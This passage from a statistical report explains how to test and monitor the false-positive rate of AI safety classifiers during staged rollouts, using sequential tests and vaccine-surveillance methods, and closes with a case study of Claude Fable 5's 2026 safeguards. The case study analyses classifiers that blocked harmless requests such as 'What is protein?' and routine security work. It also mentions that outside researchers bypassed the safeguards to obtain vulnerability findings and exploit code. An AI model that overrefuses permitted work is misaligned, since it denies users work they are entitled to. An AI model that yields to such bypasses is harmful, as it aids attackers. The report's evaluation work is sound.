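| 3,000 | 8 | 2.3% | 72% | 41% |
| 4,000 | 9 | 3.4% | 86% | 76% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 4.7% | 94% | 93% |

The extra checks raise the false-halt rate from 3.2% to 4.7%, but they stop more than half of the bad classifiers within 2,000 requests, compared with one in twelve for the single trigger. If the developer had not corrected for the repeated checks and had used a one-sided 5% test each time, the triggers would have been 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, and the false-halt rate would have been 6.5%.

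### Wald's test for two named rates

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the developer check the rate after every request. The developer chooses an acceptable and an unacceptable FPR and keeps a running score of how much better the data fit the unacceptable one. *Empirical Bayes Multistage Testing for Large-Scale Experiments* (2022) notes that when the choice is between two specific values, this test needs the fewest observations on average of any sequential test with the same error rates.

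Take an acceptable FPR of 0.1%, an unacceptable one of 0.5%, 5% false halts and 10% missed halts. The score starts at zero and changes with each harmless request:

- A false positive adds ln(0.005/0.001) = 1.609.
- Any other request adds ln(0.995/0.999), which is about −0.0040.
- The rollout halts if the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89.
- The classifier passes if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.

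One false positive isn't enough to halt the rollout, but two within about the first 80 requests are. About 560 requests without a false positive are enough to pass. A false positive along the way delays the pass by about 400 requests:

| False positives so far | Halt if the latest came by request | Pass if there are no more by request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 562 |
| 1 | – | 964 |
| 2 | 83 | 1,366 |
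| 3 | 486 | 1,768 |
| 4 | 888 | 2,170 |
| 5 | 1,290 | 2,572 |

Wald's limits are approximate because a false positive usually carries the score well past 2.89. As a result, the real rate of false halts is about 3% instead of the intended 5%, while missed halts stay at about 10%. The test takes about 870 requests on average if the true FPR is 0.1% and about 720 if it is 0.5%. The single-stage plan for the same two rates checks up to about 1,340 requests and halts at the fourth false positive, which takes about 770 requests on average if the FPR is 0.5%. Wald's test therefore saves requests mainly on good classifiers, because the single-stage plan can't pass a classifier until it has checked all 1,340 or so.

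Passing means that the data fit an FPR of 0.1% about 9.5 times as well as they fit 0.5%. It doesn't show that the FPR is below 0.1%, because other rates may fit just as well. A classifier with an FPR of 0.2%, double the acceptable rate, passes about 77% of the time. After 562 requests without a false positive, the 95% upper bound is 0.53%, so the developer can't claim an FPR below 0.5%. Claiming one below 0.1% would take at least 2,995 harmless requests.

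The test also has no maximum length. It takes longest when the FPR lies between the two named rates, averaging about 1,200 requests at 0.25%, and some runs last several thousand. The developer should set a maximum beforehand and decide what to do if the test reaches it.

### Intervals that allow unlimited checks

A developer who doesn't want to specify an unacceptable rate or plan when to check can use a confidence sequence. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of confidence intervals that are valid together over an unlimited period. The chance that every interval in a 95% confidence sequence contains the true rate is at least 95%, however often the developer checks and whatever the reason for stopping. An ordinary 95% interval has guaranteed coverage only at one sample size chosen in advance.

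An always-valid p-value works the same way for tests. If the classifier's FPR is acceptable, the chance that the p-value ever falls to 5% or below is at most 5%. Johari and colleagues construct such p-values with a mixture version of Wald's test. This test averages the likelihood ratio over many possible alternative rates, with weights chosen in advance, and stops when the average reaches 20 (1 divided by 5%). If the true rate equals the acceptable rate, the expected value of this average stays at 1. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes negative and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

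The price is delay. Suppose the developer weights the possible rates by the Beta(1, 999) distribution, which has a mean of 0.1%, and sees no false positives in n requests. The upper end of the confidence sequence is then about

(3 + ln(1 + n/999)) / n,

compared with 3/n for a single look. After 2,995 clean requests, the bound is 0.15%, not 0.1%. Getting it down to 0.1% takes about 4,740 clean requests, or 58% more. Poor weights make the delay worse but don't invalidate the guarantee. If the developer gave equal weight to every rate from 0 to 100%, the bound after 2,995 clean requests would be 0.37%.

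Johari and colleagues, all of whom had worked for or advised the testing company Optimizely, argue that sequential testing often saves time overall. A fixed test requires guessing the effect size beforehand, and a pessimistic guess makes the test very long. In their simulations, misjudging the spread of likely effects by a factor of ten lengthened the average test by less than 5%, and misjudging it by a factor of 1,000 doubled it. This is good evidence for companies that run thousands of website experiments with effects of unknown size, but a developer who already knows which two FPRs matter has less to gain from sequential testing.

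Much of the delay comes from guarding against errors at looks that will never happen, because every rollout stage ends. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) obtains narrower intervals by guaranteeing them only between a starting sample size and a chosen maximum. Two of its designs are continuous versions of the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming limits. These intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, so they need many false positives at the first look, and five or ten wouldn't be enough. With so few, a developer is better off with exact limits based on counts.

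### Vaccine safety surveillance

People who monitor vaccines for rare side effects have a very similar problem, and they use sequential tests to address it. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with several health insurers, began routine sequential monitoring in 2005 and has records covering over nine million people at a time.

Its investigators began with Wald's test and found that the result depended on which increased rate they tested for. For one new childhood vaccine, testing for a 20% increase in risk and testing for a doubling gave opposite results. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, explains that if the true increase is 20%, a test of "no increase" against "20% more" will tend to signal a problem, while a test of "no increase" against "twice the risk" will tend to find none, because 1.2 is closer to 1 than to 2.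 For the same reason, Wald's test of 0.1% against 0.5% usually passes a classifier with an FPR of 0.2%.

Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician, solved this with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It compares the acceptable rate with whichever higher rate fits the data best, so nobody has to name an unacceptable one. If c is the number of events so far and μ the number expected at the acceptable rate, the score when c exceeds μ is

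(μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ).

Investigators check the score continuously and signal a problem if it reaches a critical value, which depends on the planned length of monitoring. For a classifier with an acceptable FPR of 0.1% and a limit of 5,000 harmless requests, the expected number of false positives, μ, rises from 0 to 5. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives an exact critical value of 3.30 for a 5% chance of a false alarm. With that value, a single false positive among the first 13 requests would be enough to halt the rollout.

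Few people would want to halt on one event, and Kulldorff and Silva show that allowing it is also inefficient. If the test may signal only after at least three events, the critical value drops to 2.80. The third false positive then halts the rollout if it comes within the first 514 requests, instead of the first 423. If the true rate is three times the acceptable one, their tables show that this raises the chance of a signal from 87.6% to 90.5%. The average time to a signal falls from the equivalent of 1,780 requests to 1,730. The single trigger of ten false positives would catch such a classifier 93% of the time, but only after about 3,200 requests on average. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of three to six events.

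One of the system's best-known signals concerned MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (2010) describes how investigators counted six outcomes every week in children aged 12 to 23 months during the 42 days after vaccination. They compared the number of seizures with the number expected based on children who received the older vaccines between 2000 and 2006. The threshold kept the chance of a false signal below 5% over several years of weekly checks.

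After about 43,000 doses, the investigators had a preliminary signal that febrile seizures (seizures brought on by fever) were about twice as common 7 to 10 days after MMRV as after separate injections. They reported it in February 2008 to the committee that advises on US vaccination, which withdrew its preference for the combined vaccine. They continued monitoring until they could compare 83,107 MMRV recipients with 376,354 children who had received separate injections. The relative risk was 1.98 (95% interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one additional seizure per 2,300 doses. At that rate, the first 43,000 doses would have caused fewer than 20 additional seizures.

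In response to the signal, the investigators read the medical records, confirmed that 87% of the cases were febrile seizures, and repeated the analysis, this time comparing each child's risk period with a later period for the same child.

Variants of MaxSPRT are now standard in vaccine safety monitoring. In *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues at Pfizer (2025) reviewed 18 vaccine studies and found that 61% used one. More than half of the studies repeated their analysis weekly. In *Continuous versus group sequential analysis*, Silva and Kulldorff recommend getting data as often as possible and testing whenever new data arrive. More frequent testing lowers the power of a fixed-length study, but Kulldorff and Silva point out that extending the monitoring costs little once the system is running.

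### Automatic rollback in a release tool

Some software release tools already include sequential tests. By default, a monitored rollout in GrowthBook goes to 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of traffic, alongside a control group of equal size. The developer chooses "guardrail" metrics, such as error rates, and the tool tests them sequentially so that frequent checks don't raise the false-alarm rate. If a guardrail metric gets significantly worse, the tool automatically rolls the change back. A decline in a "signal" metric only pauses the rollout until the metric recovers.

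The tool treats any statistically certain harm as a failure, however small. If the control group has no classifier, a new safety classifier that blocks anything will increase refusals and eventually fail, even if its FPR is excellent. The developer should therefore compare it with the previous classifier or test it against a fixed limit outside the tool.

The tool also recommends releasing a change if the results are inconclusive at the end, because there is no clear evidence of harm. When false positives are rare, small rollouts will nearly always be inconclusive. With only 500 harmless requests in each group, a team that followed the recommendation would almost always release a classifier whose FPR had tripled from 0.1% to 0.3%.

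### Late and revised labels

All these tests rely on the developer knowing at once whether a flag was wrong. Reviewers may take hours or days, and in the meantime each unflagged request moves the score towards a pass. Suppose a service receives 600 harmless requests a day and reviews take two days. If Wald's test counts a flag as a false positive only after review, it will pass every classifier on the first day, at request 562.

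Vaccine investigators have the same problem because a child's outcome is unknown until the risk period ends and the records arrive. Some studies waited 12 weeks before analysing the data (Gandhi et al.). That was too slow during the COVID-19 pandemic, so researchers used the delays in earlier records to estimate how many events were still missing. A classifier team can run the test only on requests that came before the oldest unreviewed flag. For a faster warning, it can also calculate a second score that counts every unreviewed flag as a false positive, and pause the rollout if that score reaches the halt limit.

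Labels may also change after a check. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give an example in which each adverse event has a one-in-three chance of falling in the period just after vaccination if the vaccine is harmless. If the first four events all fall in that period, the test signals a problem, because the probability of this is only 1.2%. If one of the four is later found to have happened after that period, the count drops to three, and the probability of three or more is 11%. The test would not have signalled a problem with the corrected data, but the alarm has already been raised.

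In simulations of a test with a 5% limit on false alarms, two wrongly classified events raised the actual false-alarm rate to 14.4%. The proposed solution is to decide beforehand how many such errors to allow for and raise the trigger counts to match. In the simplest case, allowing for a net error of two events raises every trigger count by two. This kept false alarms at about 4% when the two errors occurred. When none occurred, the test needed about 70 events on average to detect a doubled risk, instead of 53. A developer can estimate the allowance by having a second person review old flags and counting how many judgements change.

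### Repeated requests and changing traffic

A sequential test can halt very early, so one user's repeated requests can cause a false halt more easily than in a single-stage test. In the Wald test example, a virologist who sends two similar questions in the first 80 requests can halt the rollout. If false positives always came in such pairs but the average FPR stayed at 0.1%, false halts would rise from about 3% to about 10%.

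The MMRV study counted only the first seizure for each child. If a developer likewise counts each affected user only once, the acceptable and unacceptable rates must also be shares of users, not requests. Dividing the counts by a design effect (see "How many examples a claim about a classifier needs") is less reliable here, because it corrects for clustering only on average, and the first few false positives may all come from one person.

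A change in traffic can raise a classifier's false-positive rate while barely changing its average. When rates change over time, a confidence sequence of the kind described in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) covers the average rate so far, not the current rate. If a classifier has an FPR of 0.05% for 20,000 requests and 0.5% for the next 1,000, its average is only about 0.07%. To detect such a jump, a developer can start a new test each week. Another standard method, the cumulative sum chart, uses a score like Wald's but resets it to zero whenever it would become negative, so months of good results can't offset a bad day. It has no pass limit, so it will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

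Changes over time are especially likely to distort historical comparisons. When Davis and colleagues tested their system on old data, a newer whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the one it had replaced, the opposite of what trials had shown. This was probably because the health plans had become better at recording seizures. After the investigators adjusted for the trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk. In a classifier rollout, a new reporting button or stricter reviewers could similarly make the false-positive rate appear to rise, and a control group would reveal the error.

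The first people to receive a vaccine or use a model may also differ from those who follow. Gandhi and colleagues describe an early signal of a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after the shingles vaccine Shingrix. The increase didn't persist as monitoring continued, and they note that early recipients of a vaccine tend to be at higher risk. If a developer opens the first stage to volunteers who use the model for laboratory work, the early FPR could be much higher than the final one. Choosing users at random for each stage avoids this difference between early and later users.

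### Many groups at once

A sequential test limits the chance of a false halt for one count. If a developer runs a separate 5% test for each of 20 subjects and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one test halts the rollout by mistake is up to 64%. Dividing the 5% equally allows each subject a 0.25% chance of a false halt. In Wald's test, this raises the halt limit from 2.89 to 5.89. A halt then takes at least four false positives, and four are enough only if they all occur within about the first 140 requests on that subject. For a subject with a true FPR of 0.5%, the average test length roughly doubles, from about 720 requests to about 1,400.

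That delay may be too long for a subject with little traffic. The developer can give most of the 5% to a few critical subjects, such as virology, and use the other tests only to decide which flags to read first. For those tests, it is reasonable to limit the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, because a false alarm only takes up some reviewing time. Johari and colleagues show how to control this rate with always-valid p-values.

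## Evidence after release: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with new classifiers that it expected to flag some harmless requests. The company believed the underlying model could help attackers break into computer systems or develop biological weapons, so it released the model in two forms. A small group of vetted organisations got Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, while everyone else got Fable 5, the same model with the new classifiers. Over the next three months, Anthropic published several figures on how often these classifiers intervened, and users published examples of the classifiers' mistakes.

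### The launch figure of under 5% of sessions

The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Opus 4.8 answered most requests about biology and chemistry, because Anthropic chose to release the new model with overly broad safeguards rather than delay it.

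Anthropic published much more about attacks than about false positives. An outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single-turn requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the tester used 30 public jailbreak techniques. Over 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful answers. For false positives, the launch post gives only the session average, not the number of sessions used to calculate it.

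That average could describe very different situations. In these invented examples, some sessions concern restricted subjects, and 0.5% of all other sessions fall back:

| Share of sessions on restricted subjects | Share of those sessions that fall back | Average over all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 4.5% |
| 8% | 50% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 4.4% |

A biologist would find Fable 5 useless in the first case and tolerable in the third, although the average is almost the same in both. Most biology requests fell back at launch, so biologists' experience was probably closer to the first case.

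According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, the outside testing company Artificial Analysis also saw Fable 5 fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both results are consistent with Anthropic's figure, because benchmarks contain far more science than ordinary sessions do.

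The launch figure includes correct detections, so it only sets a ceiling on the share of sessions with a false positive. It also counts sessions rather than exchanges, so comparing it with the flag rate in Anthropic's earlier shadow deployment requires the session lengths. If errors were independent and every session had 20 exchanges, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges. With 100 exchanges per session, it would be about 0.05%, the same as in the shadow deployment.

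Counting fallbacks per exchange would also be unreliable. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that a conversation stays on Opus after a fallback unless the user switches back, so an early false positive keeps later ones out of the count. If the user switches back, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again, so one mistake can produce several fallbacks.

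The harm from each false positive depended on the product. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's own apps switched models automatically when a request was flagged. A false positive there could give the user a weaker answer. The programming interface, which other companies use to build the model into their software, blocked flagged requests by default, so the user got no answer unless the developer had set up a fallback.

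### False positives in the first week

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that on 10 June a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to the older model. Later that week, the same question got a normal answer. The downgrade was a false positive by any ordinary standard, but it fits Anthropic's stated policy of sending most biology requests to Opus 4.8.

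Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, also found that Fable 5 rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics, according to longform.social. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

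The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he triggered the classifiers only when he asked the model about its own system card. He defended the tuning, arguing that the realistic alternative was Opus, a weaker model, for everyone. On this view, users who fell back to Opus in 5% of sessions should compare that with using it in 100% of them.

The argument is persuasive for people outside the restricted fields, who got a better model most of the time. Biologists lost little by the release, since they could still use Opus. But the argument justifies launching with a strict classifier more than keeping one, because a more precise classifier becomes the realistic alternative once it is available.

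### The hidden safeguards for AI development

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard that gave users no notice. If it detected work on building frontier language models, such as training infrastructure, it would deliberately make Fable's answers less useful through methods that included changing the prompt and altering the model's internal activations. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

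The second number makes the first less reassuring. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would still affect 3%. Anthropic's estimate doesn't separate frontier developers from academic researchers whose work looked similar, so it isn't an FPR either.

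Researchers objected strongly to the secrecy. A user who received a weakened answer without a notice couldn't tell it from an ordinary bad answer, and couldn't report a mistake. Critics also worried that independent testers could unknowingly measure the hidden intervention in their benchmarks.

Anthropic changed its policy the day after launch and apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". According to the programmer Simon Willison, its developer account announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. These changes let users see when the classifier had intervened but did not make it more accurate. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined these classifiers.

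### The suspension and the stricter coding classifier

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

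Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gives no figure for the increase.

The 99% is recall on one known technique, so it is weak evidence about other attacks. The missing figure for coding could matter a great deal, because an increase in coding fallbacks may barely change the average across all sessions. If half of all sessions involved coding and the share of those with a fallback rose from 2% to 3%, the average would rise by only half a percentage point. Programmers would see 50% more fallbacks, while Anthropic might still be able to say that fewer than 5% of sessions were affected.

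The new classifier may have added little protection. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic classed the bypass as minor, involving only routine defensive work. If that assessment is right, the company accepted more false positives mainly to block something attackers could already get elsewhere. The classifier was also part of the work with the government that preceded the models' return, and keeping Fable 5 offline would have had its own drawbacks (see "Setting the halt threshold for one rollout stage").

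Anthropic calls the extra blocking a "safety margin". It designs its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. The company says it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. For the user, a block inside the margin is a false positive, even though the classifier is working as intended.

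Whether a block counts as an error depends on the policy. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, with a different response for each. Dual-use work can help either attackers or defenders. Someone testing a client's network with permission may be doing high-risk dual-use work, which Fable 5 is supposed to block. Anthropic would count that block as correct, but the tester would consider it a false positive.

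### The August biology update

On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests across its products. Anthropic had consulted internal and external experts, rewritten the rules for what the classifier flags, and retrained it on new data. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5.

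The size of the cut indicates how broad the original classifier was. If the new classifier still catches every harmful or dual-use request that the old one caught, then those requests made up at most 15% of the earlier biology fallbacks, and at least 85% were requests Anthropic did not want to restrict. This is consistent with Anthropic's admission that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

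But a fall in fallbacks doesn't show that recall held. These invented figures describe two updates that each reduce fallbacks by 85% on the same traffic:

| Biology fallbacks | Old classifier | More precise classifier | Same classifier, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| On harmless requests | 9,900 | 1,400 | 1,450 |
| On harmful requests | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

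In the last column, the update halves the number of harmful requests caught. Someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell it apart from the better update.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research biology. This is some evidence that recall didn't collapse, but Anthropic doesn't report recall for either version or the number of test examples. "Generally" could describe a recall of 85% or 99%. To show that recall had held, Anthropic would need to publish a paired test of both versions on harmful requests.

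An 85% cut in biology fallbacks reduces total fallbacks by 85% multiplied by biology's share of the total, assuming the other classifiers stay the same and no session falls back for more than one reason. In a health app where biology caused 75% of fallbacks, users would see about 64% fewer. In a coding tool where it caused 10%, they would see 8.5% fewer, which many programmers wouldn't notice.

The update probably changed little for professional biologists. Their requests about viruses, toxins and drug design still fell back, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Because most everyday questions no longer triggered fallbacks, researchers probably accounted for a larger share of biology fallbacks than before.

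### Figures from Opus 5 and Fable 5.1

Anthropic released two more models that summer with looser cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the first as close to Fable 5 in general ability at half the price. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene roughly 85% less often than Fable 5's. This figure compares two different models, and Opus 5's policy also lets users search source code for vulnerabilities. The 85% in the biology update is a separate figure.

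Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic tells Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Elsewhere in the post, it describes the change as 60% fewer false positives. The two claims differ because part of the reduction comes from a new policy that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities.

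Suppose Fable 5's safeguards had intervened 100 times in a given number of sessions, and 40 of those interventions were on searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Allowing those searches would remove 40 interventions without improving the classifier. To reach a 60% reduction, the classifier would then need to remove only a third of the other 60, or 20. Both changes help users, but only the second shows that the classifier has become better at applying a fixed policy.

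Anthropic's description of the biology figure changed in a similar way. In August, it said biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%. In September, it said the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both statements could be true if such requests caused most of the earlier fallbacks. The second comes closer to describing the FPR, although it covers only the easiest part of biology.

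Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 provides better evidence than any of these percentages, because it reports separate tests of cybersecurity recall and false positives. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a test made up of harmful examples, meaning they score at or near the maximum, so a large loss of recall on those kinds of requests is unlikely. A small loss is still possible, since a perfect score on 100 independent examples would be compatible with a recall of 97%. A saturated test also can't show which of two good classifiers is better.

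To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A language model then picked out the sessions in which users did purely defensive work, such as writing secure code or fixing known flaws. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than the classifiers for Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, a smaller model.

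This comes close to measuring an FPR for defensive work, because the denominator is sessions judged harmless. The policy question is also mostly settled, because the sample contains tasks that Anthropic wants to allow. The main weaknesses are the automated labels and the choice of traffic, since people who used Opus for security work may have asked for different things from those who chose Fable. The block rate also covers only cybersecurity-related sessions, so it would greatly overstate the FPR for all users.

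The results for finding vulnerabilities are harder to generalise from. Anthropic used its monitoring probes to select that traffic, and the conversations they pick out may also be the ones a blocking classifier is most likely to flag. It is reasonable to compare classifiers on this sample, but the absolute rates wouldn't apply to unselected traffic.

The company's figures suggest that Fable 5.1 intervenes more often than Opus 5, and the system card confirms that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger. If Fable 5's interventions are set at 100, Fable 5.1's would be 40 and Opus 5's 15, a ratio of about 2.7. That ratio is unreliable because the 60% reduction for Fable 5.1 is an average for Claude Code sessions, the 85% reduction for Opus 5 was a forecast, and users of the two models may bring different work. OpenAI's forecast for its own cybersecurity safeguards had no number, so it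 can't be included in this comparison.

### What complaints and appeals can reveal

User reports are useful for finding mistakes that nobody thought to test for, and a single report can expose a fault that affects thousands of people. A developer may write hundreds of difficult virology prompts and never include a question as simple as what protein is. When someone publishes such an example, the developer can usually see at once that the request was harmless, reproduce the error and look for others like it.

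User reports are less helpful when the user can't see what caused the block. Anthropic says Fable's classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user may report that a harmless question was blocked when a paragraph in an attached document triggered the classifier. The developer needs the whole context to classify the error. The 30-day retention of Fable 5 traffic that Anthropic announced at launch was meant partly to help with this.

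An FPR can't be calculated from the number of user reports, because that requires a complete count of false positives and the number of harmless requests. If 200 people report a wrongful fallback, there may have been 2,000 false positives if 10% were reported, or 20,000 if 1% were. The reporting rate also changes for reasons unrelated to the classifier. A developer whose software receives a refusal has much more reason to complain than a user who gets a good answer from Opus. Press coverage can increase reports, and users who have given up on the product stop sending them.

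A developer could estimate the reporting rate by reviewing a random sample of fallbacks. Suppose reviewers find 400 harmless ones, and users had reported 8 of them. The reporting rate is then 2%, and 200 reports would correspond to about 10,000 false positives. Because the sample contains only eight reports, the 95% interval for that total runs from roughly 5,000 to 23,000. The reviewed sample alone would give a much more precise estimate of the total.

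Appeals provide better labels than complaints because someone examines each case, but the people who appeal are not a random sample of flagged users. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 requests, half of them harmless. If 4% of the wrongly flagged users appeal and 0.4% of the correctly flagged ones do, the developer receives 22 appeals and should grant 20, a success rate of 91%, although only 50% of the flags were wrong. Applications to Anthropic's access programmes for security specialists and life scientists have the same bias, since people with legitimate jobs and time to complete the vetting are the most likely to apply.

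Reports of misses have the same limits. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. A submission can prove that a weakness exists, but a lack of submissions doesn't measure recall, because attackers who find a jailbreak may keep it to themselves.

Anthropic appears to have internal estimates of the false-positive rate for each category. According to its help page, it charges for some requests that the biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any answer appears, because those categories had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for requests blocked at that point in other categories, such as cybersecurity. The rates themselves aren't on the page. Biology's ranking also depends on how a false positive is defined, since a virologist's legitimate question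 that falls back may count as a correct detection.
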